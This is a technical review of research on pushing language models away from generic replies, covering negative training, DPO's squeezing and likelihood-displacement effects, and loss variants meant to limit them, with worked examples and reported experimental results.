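Csaky and colleagues deleted the high-scoring replies instead of using them as negatives. They removed about 7% of the message–reply pairs in DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, because the replies scored above 1. A model trained on the rest did better than the original model on 16 of 17 automatic measures, all except the share of distinct words. The researchers did no human evaluation.

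These two tests detect different features of a generic reply. High frequency in the model's output shows that the reply is likely by default, and high source entropy shows that it suits many messages. But because source entropy is calculated from human conversations, it would miss a phrase that a model overuses and people rarely write.

Both tests also count only exact matches, so "I don't know" and "I really don't know, Tom" count as unrelated replies. Csaky and colleagues tried grouping similar sentences before calculating the entropy. The groups caught many variants of "How are you?", but one group contained over 5,000 sentences with no clear connection, and filtering by group worked worse than filtering by exact match.

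Rewordings may be less of a problem if making one reply less probable does the same to similar replies, as Li, Monroe and colleagues expected. He and Glass tested a similar idea with insults. They searched for messages that would make the Ubuntu model assign a high probability to a given insult, then trained the model against 500 insults. The search's success rate fell from 12.6% to 2% on 500 differently worded insults held out of training. This suggests that training against a list of replies can also affect replies that aren't on the list, although dull replies may behave differently from insults.

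### A teacher that gives dull replies

In *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2022) identify two kinds of reply that can avoid a frequency penalty. Some are empty but rare, and others begin with a stock phrase and continue with nonsense that makes the whole reply unique. One example, from a model trained with unlikelihood, begins "I see. Is not allowed to be a good thing. Birthday. Birthday."

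Their alternative reverses knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. They sort the training pairs by source entropy and train a "negative teacher" on the top half, so that it gives a generic reply to any message. The student then learns from the full dataset while moving away from the teacher. At each position, its loss includes

$$-\sum_{k} p_N(k)\,\log\big(1 - p_S(k)\big)$$

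where $p_N(k)$ and $p_S(k)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to word $k$. This is the unlikelihood loss applied to the whole vocabulary, with each word weighted by how likely the teacher is to use it. Further terms push the student's internal activations away from the teacher's. The weight on all these terms rises during training and then falls, and at its peak the weight on imitating people is zero.

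Li, Feng and colleagues varied the source of the negatives on DailyDialog and measured the share of distinct word pairs in the student's replies.

| Negatives | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 3.1% |
| Random replies from the generic half of the data | 1.1% |
| Teacher trained on the less generic half | 4.1% |
| Generic teacher's likeliest reply to each message | 6.2% |
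| Generic teacher's full probabilities | 6.8% |

Using random generic replies as negatives made the student's replies less varied than ordinary training did, so being generic isn't enough to make a reply a useful negative. Negatives worked when they were replies a dull model would give to that particular message. Using the dull model's full probabilities helped only a little more. A teacher trained on the less generic half of the data also raised variety somewhat, which suggests that part of the gain comes from moving away from any similar model, dull or not.

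Three annotators also compared replies to 50 messages. Each cell shows the share of comparisons that negative distillation won, then the share that the other method won. The rest were ties.

| Compared with | Informativeness | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.3% to 4.0% | 48.0% to 17.3% | 14.7% to 9.3% |
| Negative training | 31.3% to 30.0% | 54.7% to 13.3% | 91.3% to 0.7% |
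| Unlikelihood training | 44.7% to 26.7% | 66.0% to 10.7% | 92.7% to 0.0% |

The fluency results may be unfair to the older methods. The sample replies from negative training run on, a problem He and Glass had corrected by reducing the penalty on the end-of-sentence token. For unlikelihood training, Li, Feng and colleagues used the strongest penalty that Li, Roller and colleagues had tried, which gave the highest perplexity. With beam search and a length penalty, negative training produced more varied replies than ordinary training and scored closer to it on overlap with human replies.

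### Variety without information

Negative distillation and negative training scored almost the same on informativeness, even though annotators rated one far more fluent and relevant than the other. Either the better method added little information, or the annotators gave garbled replies some credit for unusual words.

He and Glass acknowledge that more diverse replies were not always more informative, and that some were unrelated to the message. When a speaker in one telephone conversation described some long-haired cats, the model replied "i 've been in a very very good shape" after negative training, where the original model had replied "i do n't know". This may be partly because the models were small, with a single hidden layer of 600 units. He and Glass also trained the Switchboard model on only 1,100 conversations, so it may have learned few alternatives to its stock replies.

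Negative distillation had the same problem. When a customer complained that a phone kept turning itself off, the ordinary model answered, "What's the problem?" The model trained with negative distillation answered, "I am calling to tell you that he is in the right desk." The first reply is generic and ignores the problem the customer just described, but the conversation could at least continue from there.

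## Where probability goes when a generic response is pushed down

Lowering the probability of one reply raises the probability of others, but the dialogue experiments showed that those others are not necessarily better. Which replies gain depends on how the model calculates its probabilities and on how likely the rejected reply was at the start.

### One update on four replies

A language model first gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit and written $z$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

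$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The candidates in a real model are tokens, but whole replies are easier to follow. Suppose a model knows only four ways to thank Ruth for looking after the dog:

- G, the generic reply, has probability 0.70: "Thank you so much for taking such wonderful care of Biscuit!"
- A, the runner-up, has 0.20: "We can't thank you enough for looking after Biscuit!"
- B has 0.08: "Thanks for having the dog. I owe you one."
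- T, the target, has 0.02: "Biscuit came home fatter and misses your fence. Thank you."

To make a reply $l$ less likely, training lowers $\log p_l = z_l - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. This quantity has slope $1-p_l$ with respect to the reply's own logit and slope $-p_j$ with respect to any other logit $z_j$. One update of size $\eta$ moves each logit against its slope:

$$z_l \leftarrow z_l - \eta\,(1-p_l), \qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j + \eta\,p_j \quad (j \neq l)$$

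The rejected reply's logit falls, and each other reply's logit rises by $\eta$ times its own probability. With $\eta = 1$, rejecting G lowers its logit by 0.30 and raises A's by 0.20, B's by 0.08 and T's by 0.02. Choosing a reply has the opposite effect on every logit. The table gives the probabilities after one update of each kind. Real updates are much smaller but would move the probabilities in the same directions in these cases.

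| Reply | Start | Reject G | Reject T | Choose T and reject G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| A | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| T | 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.09 |

Rejecting G frees about 0.10 of probability, of which 78% goes to A and 3% to T. If the other replies had shared it in proportion to their starting probabilities, A would have received only 67%, so the update raises the second most likely reply by more than its starting probability would suggest. A is also a stock thank-you note, so most of the probability removed from the model's main default goes to its second one.

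Rejecting T raises G's probability by 0.11. Less than 0.02 of that comes from T, and the rest comes from A and B, which were not examples in the update. The logits of A and B rise too, but G's logit rises by 0.70, which increases the sum in the softmax enough that the probabilities of A and B fall.

When the update chooses T and rejects G together, choosing T lowers the logits of A and B by exactly as much as rejecting G raises them. Those two logits don't change, while G's falls by 1 and T's rises by 1. G's decline leaves more probability for every other reply, and A still gains the most, but T's probability more than quadruples. Two more updates of the same size would make T the most likely reply, with a probability of 0.56.

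### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the pattern in the "Reject T" column the squeezing effect. When training pushes down an unlikely response, most of the freed probability goes to the response that was already most likely. For a model with a single adjustable layer before the softmax, they prove that a negative update always lowers the probability of the rejected response and always raises that of the most likely other response. The effect on the remaining responses depends on the starting distribution. The freed probability spreads evenly if all responses start out equally likely, but if one dominates, all the others tend to fall, and they fall further when the rejected response was already unlikely.

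They illustrated this with a model that chooses among 50 classes and starts out confident in classes 5 to 11. Pushing down class 11, the most likely class, moved its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. Pushing down class 42, which started with a probability of about 0.00001, sharply raised the probability of class 11 and lowered all the others, including classes 6, 9 and 10.

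Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to other prompts and random strings of words. Almost all of these lost probability. To find out where it had gone, they recorded the probability of the model's current top-ranked token at every position in each chosen response. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, faster than supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses.

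Each of these top tokens follows a piece of somebody else's text, so together they don't form a reply the model would write. The result shows that the model became more confident about its next token, but doesn't directly show that stock answers became more common. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this growing confidence could explain why models trained with DPO for too long repeat phrases.

The same arithmetic applies to responses with a negative advantage in reinforcement learning. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves this for GRPO, and *SPS* (2026) also describes it.

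If unlikely negatives cause the damage, making them more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by running supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then running DPO as usual. Before DPO, the resulting model did slightly worse than one trained in the ordinary way in comparisons scored by judge models. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of the comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. The other responses also lost probability more slowly.

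A developer who uses the model's own default answers as negatives needs this step less, because the model already assigns those answers high probability. The step matters more when the generic examples come from another model, whose stock phrases the model being trained may rarely produce.

### A likely negative becomes an unlikely one

A model's own generic answer starts out like G, but successful training makes it less likely, and further updates then affect it as they would T. The next table shows five consecutive updates that reject G, with $\eta = 1$ and no chosen reply.

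| Updates | G | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.010 |

For the first two updates, every reply except the generic one, G, gains probability. By the third, A is the new default, and the target, T, loses probability from then on. After five updates the model almost never gives G, but it is more predictable than before and half as likely to write T. This would count as a success under a deviation score that treats only G as the default.

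Fresh on-policy negatives make this outcome less likely. Once G has fallen to 0.08, the model writes it about once in twelve samples, so G rarely appears as a negative. Most samples are now A, and a test that classifies A as generic will start rejecting A instead. He and Glass's frequency threshold had a similar effect.

A fixed dataset, by contrast, uses G as the rejected response in every epoch, even after the model has become unlikely to produce it. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, argues that this strengthens squeezing late in DPO training, and that on-policy training often works better partly because its negatives remain likely under the model. Default answers collected once, before training, are on-policy only at the start.

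### Losses with and without a floor

If the table continued, G would approach zero but never reach it, because a loss made only of $\log p$ for rejected responses has no minimum.

The push also grows as G becomes less likely. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, point out that the push on the rejected logit is proportional to $1-p$, which is 0.30 when G's probability is 0.70 and 0.98 when it is 0.02. In supervised fine-tuning, the same factor weakens the push as a response becomes more likely.

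Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied purely negative training as a way to make models forget particular data, which in their tests was a set of biographies of invented authors. Each update can move the logits by a roughly constant amount even when the model has already forgotten an example, so the model keeps drifting from its starting point. It soon lost all its general abilities and wrote gibberish.

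Their alternative drops the chosen response from the DPO loss and keeps the reference model:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(1 + \Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss can't fall below zero. It starts with the same push as the purely negative loss, and the push fades as the response becomes less likely than under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, once each token in a 100-token response has fallen to about 61% of its original probability, the response receives only about 1% of the original push. The method still doesn't specify a replacement response, so the softmax determines where the freed probability goes.

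DPO also has a floor of zero, but its brake depends on the chosen response too. Let $m = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$ be the margin, the difference on which the DPO loss depends. DPO multiplies each update by

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 when the margin $m$ reaches 10 and 0.007 when it reaches 50. A pair the policy already separates well therefore has little further effect.

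This brake can act too late in two situations. One is when the responses are nearly identical. Mao and colleagues give the example of two solutions that differ in a single digit, where the model assigns probability 0.8 to the right digit and 0.05 to the wrong one. If the reference model gave the two digits equal probability, the margin is only 2.8, and the factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.43. A generic note and a specific one usually differ in many words, so their margin can grow much larger.

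The other situation is more relevant to negative anchors from outside sources. The brake depends on the margin, not on how unlikely the rejected response is, so a response that was very rare before training still gets the full push on the first update. Unlikelihood training, described earlier for dialogue systems, avoids this problem because its push on the rejected logit is proportional to $p$ instead of $1-p$.

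Two later methods similarly weaken DPO's push against rejected responses that are already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, gives a rejected response less weight when its tokens have a low average log-probability under the model. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) multiplies $\Delta(y_l)$ by a gate between 0 and 1. At the paper's usual setting, the gate is 0.99 when the rejected response's tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.20, 0.5 at 0.10 and 0.08 at 0.05.

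Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on a small model, Pythia-410M, using 5,000 pairs from a public dataset. The figures below are changes in log-probability from the start of preference training, except for the margin.

| Method | Growth in margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on both responses | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
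| Cal-DPO (holds rewards near fixed targets) | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| DPO with the gate | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Plain DPO has the largest margin and lowers the probability of other responses the most. Even the chosen responses lose probability, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, in the second row, somewhat reduces the loss for unrelated responses but not for the chosen ones. This is compatible with their results, in which other responses lost probability more slowly and the output was rated higher.

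The gate's success is consistent with the idea that the harm comes from pushing down responses that are already unlikely, but it doesn't prove it. Reducing $\Delta(y_l)$ also slows the growth of the margin, so training pushes the chosen response up more strongly for longer. Cal-DPO does almost as well without checking whether a rejected response is rare. The table better supports the broader conclusion that some limit on the push is useful.

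### Sequences of tokens

A real model applies the softmax once for each token, so squeezing depends on how likely each token was given the text before it, not on how likely the whole reply was.

In the generic note to Ruth, the word "care" is almost certain after "thank you so much for taking such wonderful". If its probability is 0.99, rejecting it lowers its logit by only $0.01\eta$. Rejection mainly affects words that had likely alternatives, such as the opening "Dear".

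Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so using its output as a negative pushes down only those tokens. A sampled answer also includes some less likely tokens, and pushing one of those down makes the usual token in that position more likely. An on-policy negative can therefore strengthen the default at some positions while weakening it at others.

The cancellation in the four-reply example also becomes incomplete when the replies are sequences of words. Choosing T and rejecting G did not change the logits of A and B because both updates applied to the same set of probabilities. Two notes that begin "Dear Ruth" and "Ruth, Biscuit" share only the context before their first word. Each later word follows different text, and Ren explains that the positive and negative updates then no longer cancel fully.

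Ren checked this by training a small model, which predicts each of 16 tokens from the previous one, on random sequences. Positive updates alone made its predictions flatter. Adding equally strong negative updates made them noticeably more peaked. Since the sequences were random, their content can't explain the difference. Ren's explanation is that each positive update raises the probability of its own target token, so many of them spread probability across tokens, while negative updates on different tokens all move probability to the same few tokens that are already most likely.

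### Shared parameters

The logits in a language model all depend on the same parameters, unlike the independent logits in the four-reply model, so an update on one response also changes the probabilities of similar responses. Ren and Sutherland found that paraphrases of rejected responses lost probability faster than paraphrases of chosen responses, although neither set of paraphrases appeared in training.

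The runner-up's advantage could shrink if it resembles the rejected response. Suppose the rejected response G and the runner-up A are so similar that any push on one's logit moves the other's by 80% as much. Rejecting G now lowers its probability from 0.70 to 0.67, and A rises from 0.20 to only 0.21 instead of 0.28. B gains slightly more than A. A negative anchor may then weaken a whole family of generic replies but have a smaller effect on the specific reply it targets.

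A side observation by Ren and Sutherland suggests that such families exist. When they fine-tuned a model on one response written by ChatGPT, its probabilities for other ChatGPT responses changed in much the same way, however different their meanings. They suspect that shared idioms and phrases are the cause. This was supervised fine-tuning on small models, so it remains uncertain how much pushing down one generic answer would also push down others.

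Shared parameters can also move probability to a token that no one would predict from the softmax example. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank four responses to driving situations. The trained model ranked the best response first on 99.5% of new lists. But 89% of the probability that moved during training went to a single meaningless token, "textt", and almost every answer turned into repetitions of it. The starting model had ranked that token far down its vocabulary. Fourteen of the 17 starting models they tried collapsed onto one token or the forms of one word.

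The cause was a shift in the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that its last layer converts into logits. Training moved this list in nearly the same direction at every position, for both chosen and rejected responses. In the runs examined, the shift lowered the log-probability of both by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3 on average, so a loss that depends only on the gap barely changed. The shift also raised the logit of one token at every position. Adding the shift to a copy of the starting model without this training reproduced the collapse, but adding random shifts of the same size did not.

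How far a loss keeps pushing strongly affected whether the model collapsed. The ranking loss averages log-probability over the tokens of a response, and at the setting used it kept pushing until the gap between responses reached about 42 per token. DPO sums the log-probabilities instead, so its push falls to 1% of its starting value at a gap of about 0.3 per token across a typical response. Ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ did not collapse even with three times the training, whereas adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse. SimPO, a popular loss that also averages over tokens, stops pushing at about 2.4 per token. It collapsed in the longer runs that started from base models and updated all their parameters, but not in runs that started from a supervised fine-tuned model.

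## Why the preferred response can also lose probability

DPO training widens the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses, which can happen even as both become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues define likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses over a training run in which the preference loss also falls. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

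### Three outcomes with the same loss

Suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −40 to the specific note to Ruth and −30 to the generic note. A developer runs DPO with the specific note as the chosen response and the generic note as the rejected one. The table shows three invented outcomes, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Outcome | Chosen | Rejected | $\Delta(y_w)$ | $\Delta(y_l)$ | Margin | Loss |
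|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −26 | −36 | +14 | −6 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Both rise | −15 | −25 | +25 | +5 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Both fall | −46 | −56 | −6 | −26 | 20 | 0.13 |

The loss depends only on the margin, so it is the same for all three. In the last row, the policy has become about 400 times less likely to write the specific note, and both notes have lost probability to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

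*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a real run of this kind, which trained the small model GPT-2 Medium on 100 preference pairs. Between the first epoch and the thousandth, the average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for the chosen responses and from −259 to −437 for the rejected ones. Few developers would train for a thousand epochs, but the average for the chosen responses had already fallen by 33 after a hundred epochs.

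In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes only in the probabilities of responses in the dataset, instead of all possible responses. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as every response in it, the best policy for that objective gives each response in the dataset, including the chosen one, at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability.

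### Why shared parameters matter

This freedom doesn't explain why the chosen response's probability falls. It would never fall in the earlier model of four replies, where each reply has its own logit. A DPO step in that model raises the chosen logit and lowers the rejected one by equal amounts, so the chosen response's log-probability changes at the rate $1 - p_w + p_l$, which is always positive. The fall must therefore come from parameters that different responses share.

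One such shared quantity is the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes the logits. Each token has its own list, called its unembedding, and its logit is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state towards the list for "No" and away from the list for "Never". In this invented example, each list has two numbers, one for how negative the word is and one for how everyday it is.

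| Word | Negative, everyday | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 2, 1 | −1 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Never (rejected) | 3, 0 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Yes | −2, 1 | +3 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

Subtracting the list for "Never" from the list for "No" gives −1 and 1, so the hidden state becomes less negative and more everyday. "Yes" fits that direction best, so it gains the most probability. The gap between "No" and "Never" still widens by 2, so the loss falls. Real training also changes the words' own lists, which raises the probability of "No", so whether "No" loses probability overall depends on which effect is larger.

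Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model said in one word whether it agreed. They briefly fine-tuned the model on the preferred word, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The probabilities below show the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs that each used a different prompt.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen | Words that gained |
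|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

When the two words had opposite meanings, as in the first row, the probability went to other spellings of the chosen word, which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words with the opposite meaning. Earlier explanations for the loss were long responses, large numbers of examples or the initial fine-tuning. But the chosen word also lost probability in these runs, which used one prompt and one-word answers, and models without the initial fine-tuning behaved similarly.

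### A score that predicts the fall

For longer responses, the hidden states at every position matter. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states along the chosen response and $H_l$ the sum along the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The score is zero if the two sums are identical and negative if they point in unrelated directions. It is positive if $H_l$ points the same way as $H_w$ but is longer. Hidden states from different responses mostly point in similar directions, so a long rejected response tends to score high. This could affect negative anchors, since an assistant's default answer is often longer than a person's. A length-normalised version of the score reduces this effect.

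To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in two public datasets, took five groups of 512 pairs from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of model-written answers, the probability of the chosen responses rose in the lowest-scoring groups and fell more as the groups' scores increased. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted these drops.

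### A model trained to refuse that refused less

Razin and colleagues also trained two assistants to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals.

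After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. The training did not reward helpfulness, so this was not a trade of safety for usefulness. Pairs of two refusals, like "No" over "Never", had high scores. Training on those pairs alone also reduced refusals, as did training on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal.

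A dataset for removing generic answers could easily contain pairs in which both answers are generic. If a model writes two thank-you notes made of stock phrases, a judge still has to choose one, and training on that choice may raise the probability of some other response instead of either note.

### When the chosen response is an edited generic one

Another way to make a pair is to edit the generic answer and use the edited version as the chosen response. Suppose an editor changes "such wonderful care of Biscuit" to "such good care of Biscuit" and leaves the rest of the note unchanged. Every word before the edit has the same context in both versions, so its probability cancels out of the margin. Training on this pair therefore doesn't push the probability of "Dear Ruth, thank you so much" up or down, although it is one of the most generic parts of the note.

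When the preferred response has "good" where the rejected one has "wonderful", the training signal comes mainly from the difference between those two words, much as it does with "No" and "Never". Training pushes the model away from enthusiasm, and the word that gains probability could be "adequate" rather than "good". The words after the edit have slightly different contexts in the two responses, so their effects on the model cancel only in part.

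Lightly edited pairs probably have high length-normalised scores, because most of their hidden states are nearly the same. Razin and colleagues did not test a dataset of such pairs. Their finding that the number of edits is a poor predictor is only limited reassurance, because UltraFeedback's pairs come from different models and most are presumably separate answers. A developer can calculate the scores before training with one pass over the data. Rewriting both the opening and the content avoids much of the overlap. Anchored preference optimization, covered later, lets the developer specify whether each response's probability should rise or fall.

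### Changing the loss

Several remedies change the loss so that it can distinguish the outcomes in the first table, and some of them reappear later in work on character training. The next table gives the value of each loss before training and for two of those outcomes, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a chosen note of 40 tokens. The likelihood term is added to the DPO loss, while each of the other formulas replaces the expression inside $\sigma$.

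| Loss | Formula | Before | Both fall | Chosen rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]$ | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | adds $-\tfrac{1}{40}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ | 1.69 | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| DPO-Positive | $\beta[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - 5\max(0, -\Delta(y_w))]$ | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| DPO-Shift | $\beta[\Delta(y_w) - 0.95\,\Delta(y_l)]$ | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
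| Bounded-DPO | $\beta[\Delta(y_w) - \log(0.5\,e^{\Delta(y_l)} + 0.5)]$ | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.21 |

At these settings, only DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO make the outcome where both fall worse than no training at all.

Adding the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss can keep that response from losing probability. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, tested this on school mathematics, pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones that Llama-2-70B-chat had written. After one round, the model solved 73.1% of the test problems with the added term, against 61.8% with plain DPO on the same pairs. The chosen solutions lost probability under plain DPO and gained it with the added term. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone reached 65.2% and raised the probability of the incorrect solutions almost as much as that of the correct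 ones, which supports keeping the negatives in training.

The term's weight $\alpha$ is hard to set. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version of the term that is not divided by length. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, its initial push on the chosen response is 20 times that of DPO, and it does not fade as the margin grows. A small Qwen model trained this way moved far from its reference model, and the probability it gave the chosen responses approached 1. It scored 26.9% on school mathematics, slightly below plain DPO's 27.5%. Pang and colleagues divide the term by length, which makes its initial push on a 200-token response a tenth of DPO's, so the same $\alpha$ has a very different effect.

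Keeping the chosen response's probability steady doesn't protect a model's other abilities, either. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to prefer long, detailed financial answers, using a likelihood term with a weight of 0.5. The chosen responses stayed near their starting probability, and over 96% of the margin came from pushing down the rejected ones. Accuracy at extracting facts from filings barely changed, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories, where the right answer is a bare label, fell by 30 points. Yuan did not run the training without the likelihood term, so it is unclear what caused the drop. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that take both images and text, where a different constraint holds the chosen response steady and training mostly pushes down the rejected one.

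DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference. The penalty disappears once the response is back at its reference level, so it does not push the response any higher. A larger fall in the rejected response can also outweigh the penalty. If the chosen note stays at −46 and the rejected one falls to −86, the loss is back to 0.13. In a small experiment by Cho and colleagues with four possible responses per prompt, DPO-Positive left one chosen response almost exactly at its starting probability and, like DPO, failed to suppress some responses outside the data.

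In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) weaken the push against the rejected response by multiplying its term by a number $f$ between 0 and 1. They prove that this leaves the chosen response more probable than a DPO step would if the updates that raise each response's probability point in similar directions. That was true of 71% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. For the rest, the change would leave the chosen response less probable than DPO would. The method also tends to reduce the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly.

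With $f = 0.95$, the model predicted held-out chosen responses much better than with DPO, with a perplexity of 4.5 against 19.0. But its conversation scores did not clearly improve. On MT-Bench, which another model grades out of 10, Llama 3-8B scored 6.44 at that setting, 6.74 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.12 with $f = 0.5$, compared with 6.51 for plain DPO. This uneven pattern suggests that part of the difference is noise. It also suggests that much of the displacement in ordinary chat training is benign, since reversing it did little to improve the answers.

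Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO limits how much lowering the rejected response's probability can increase the margin. It replaces that probability in the loss with an average of the response's probabilities under the policy and the reference. With equal weights, the average cannot fall below half the reference probability, so the limit is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Any further increase must come from raising the chosen response's probability. For a single pair, if every step lowers the loss, the chosen response keeps at least half its reference probability.

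In single runs on two sizes of Qwen model, the method beat DPO by less than 2 points on an instruction-following test. The limit could be a drawback for negative anchors. Once a generic note's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, the direct push on it is only about 9% as strong as under DPO at the same value inside $\sigma$. If the note has 100 tokens, each token has lost only about 2% of its probability on average, so much of the generic wording may remain.

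Pipano and colleagues' SquaredPO has a similar limit. It divides $\beta$ by each response's probability ratio to the reference, which strengthens the resistance to a fall in the chosen response's probability but also ends the downward push on the rejected response early. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the chosen response's probability unchanged, that push has almost disappeared by the time the rejected response is a fiftieth as likely as before.

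**A per-token KL penalty.** DPO looks only at the probabilities of the tokens in the two responses, so it has no direct control over which alternatives gain. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, compare the full next-token probabilities of the reference and the policy at each position and add up the KL divergences along a response $y$:

$$K(y) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

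The first version subtracts $\beta[K(y_l) - K(y_w)]$ inside $\sigma$, which penalises the policy for changing more along the rejected response than along the chosen one. This penalty was added because DPO caused much faster change along rejected responses. But the penalty is also a difference, so change along the chosen response lowers the loss.

The calculation needs the reference model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, whereas DPO needs only those of the tokens in the response. The penalty also conflicts with the purpose of a negative anchor, because it discourages changes to the reference model's next-token probabilities along a generic response, and those are the default that the developer wants to change.

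Negative preference optimization, described in the previous section, has no chosen response, so it can't keep one from losing probability. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined it with ordinary training on data the model should retain. They expected this to preserve the model's general abilities. It also improved forgetting as the weight on the added training rose to about 2, but forgetting got worse again at a weight of 5.

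After this training, the model answered questions about the writers it was meant to forget with wrong facts, in sentences built much like the original ones. That is fine for removing private data, but fixing a generic answer means changing the template and keeping the facts. Another experiment used DPO with variants of "I don't know" as the chosen responses. The models then gave such replies to common-sense questions too, so a set of near-identical chosen responses had become a new default.

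### Removing or reusing similar pairs

Filtering removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement and leaves the loss function unchanged. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. This prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than adding a likelihood term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Filtering this strictly discards at least 85% of the data, although a dataset with fewer near-identical pairs would presumably lose less.

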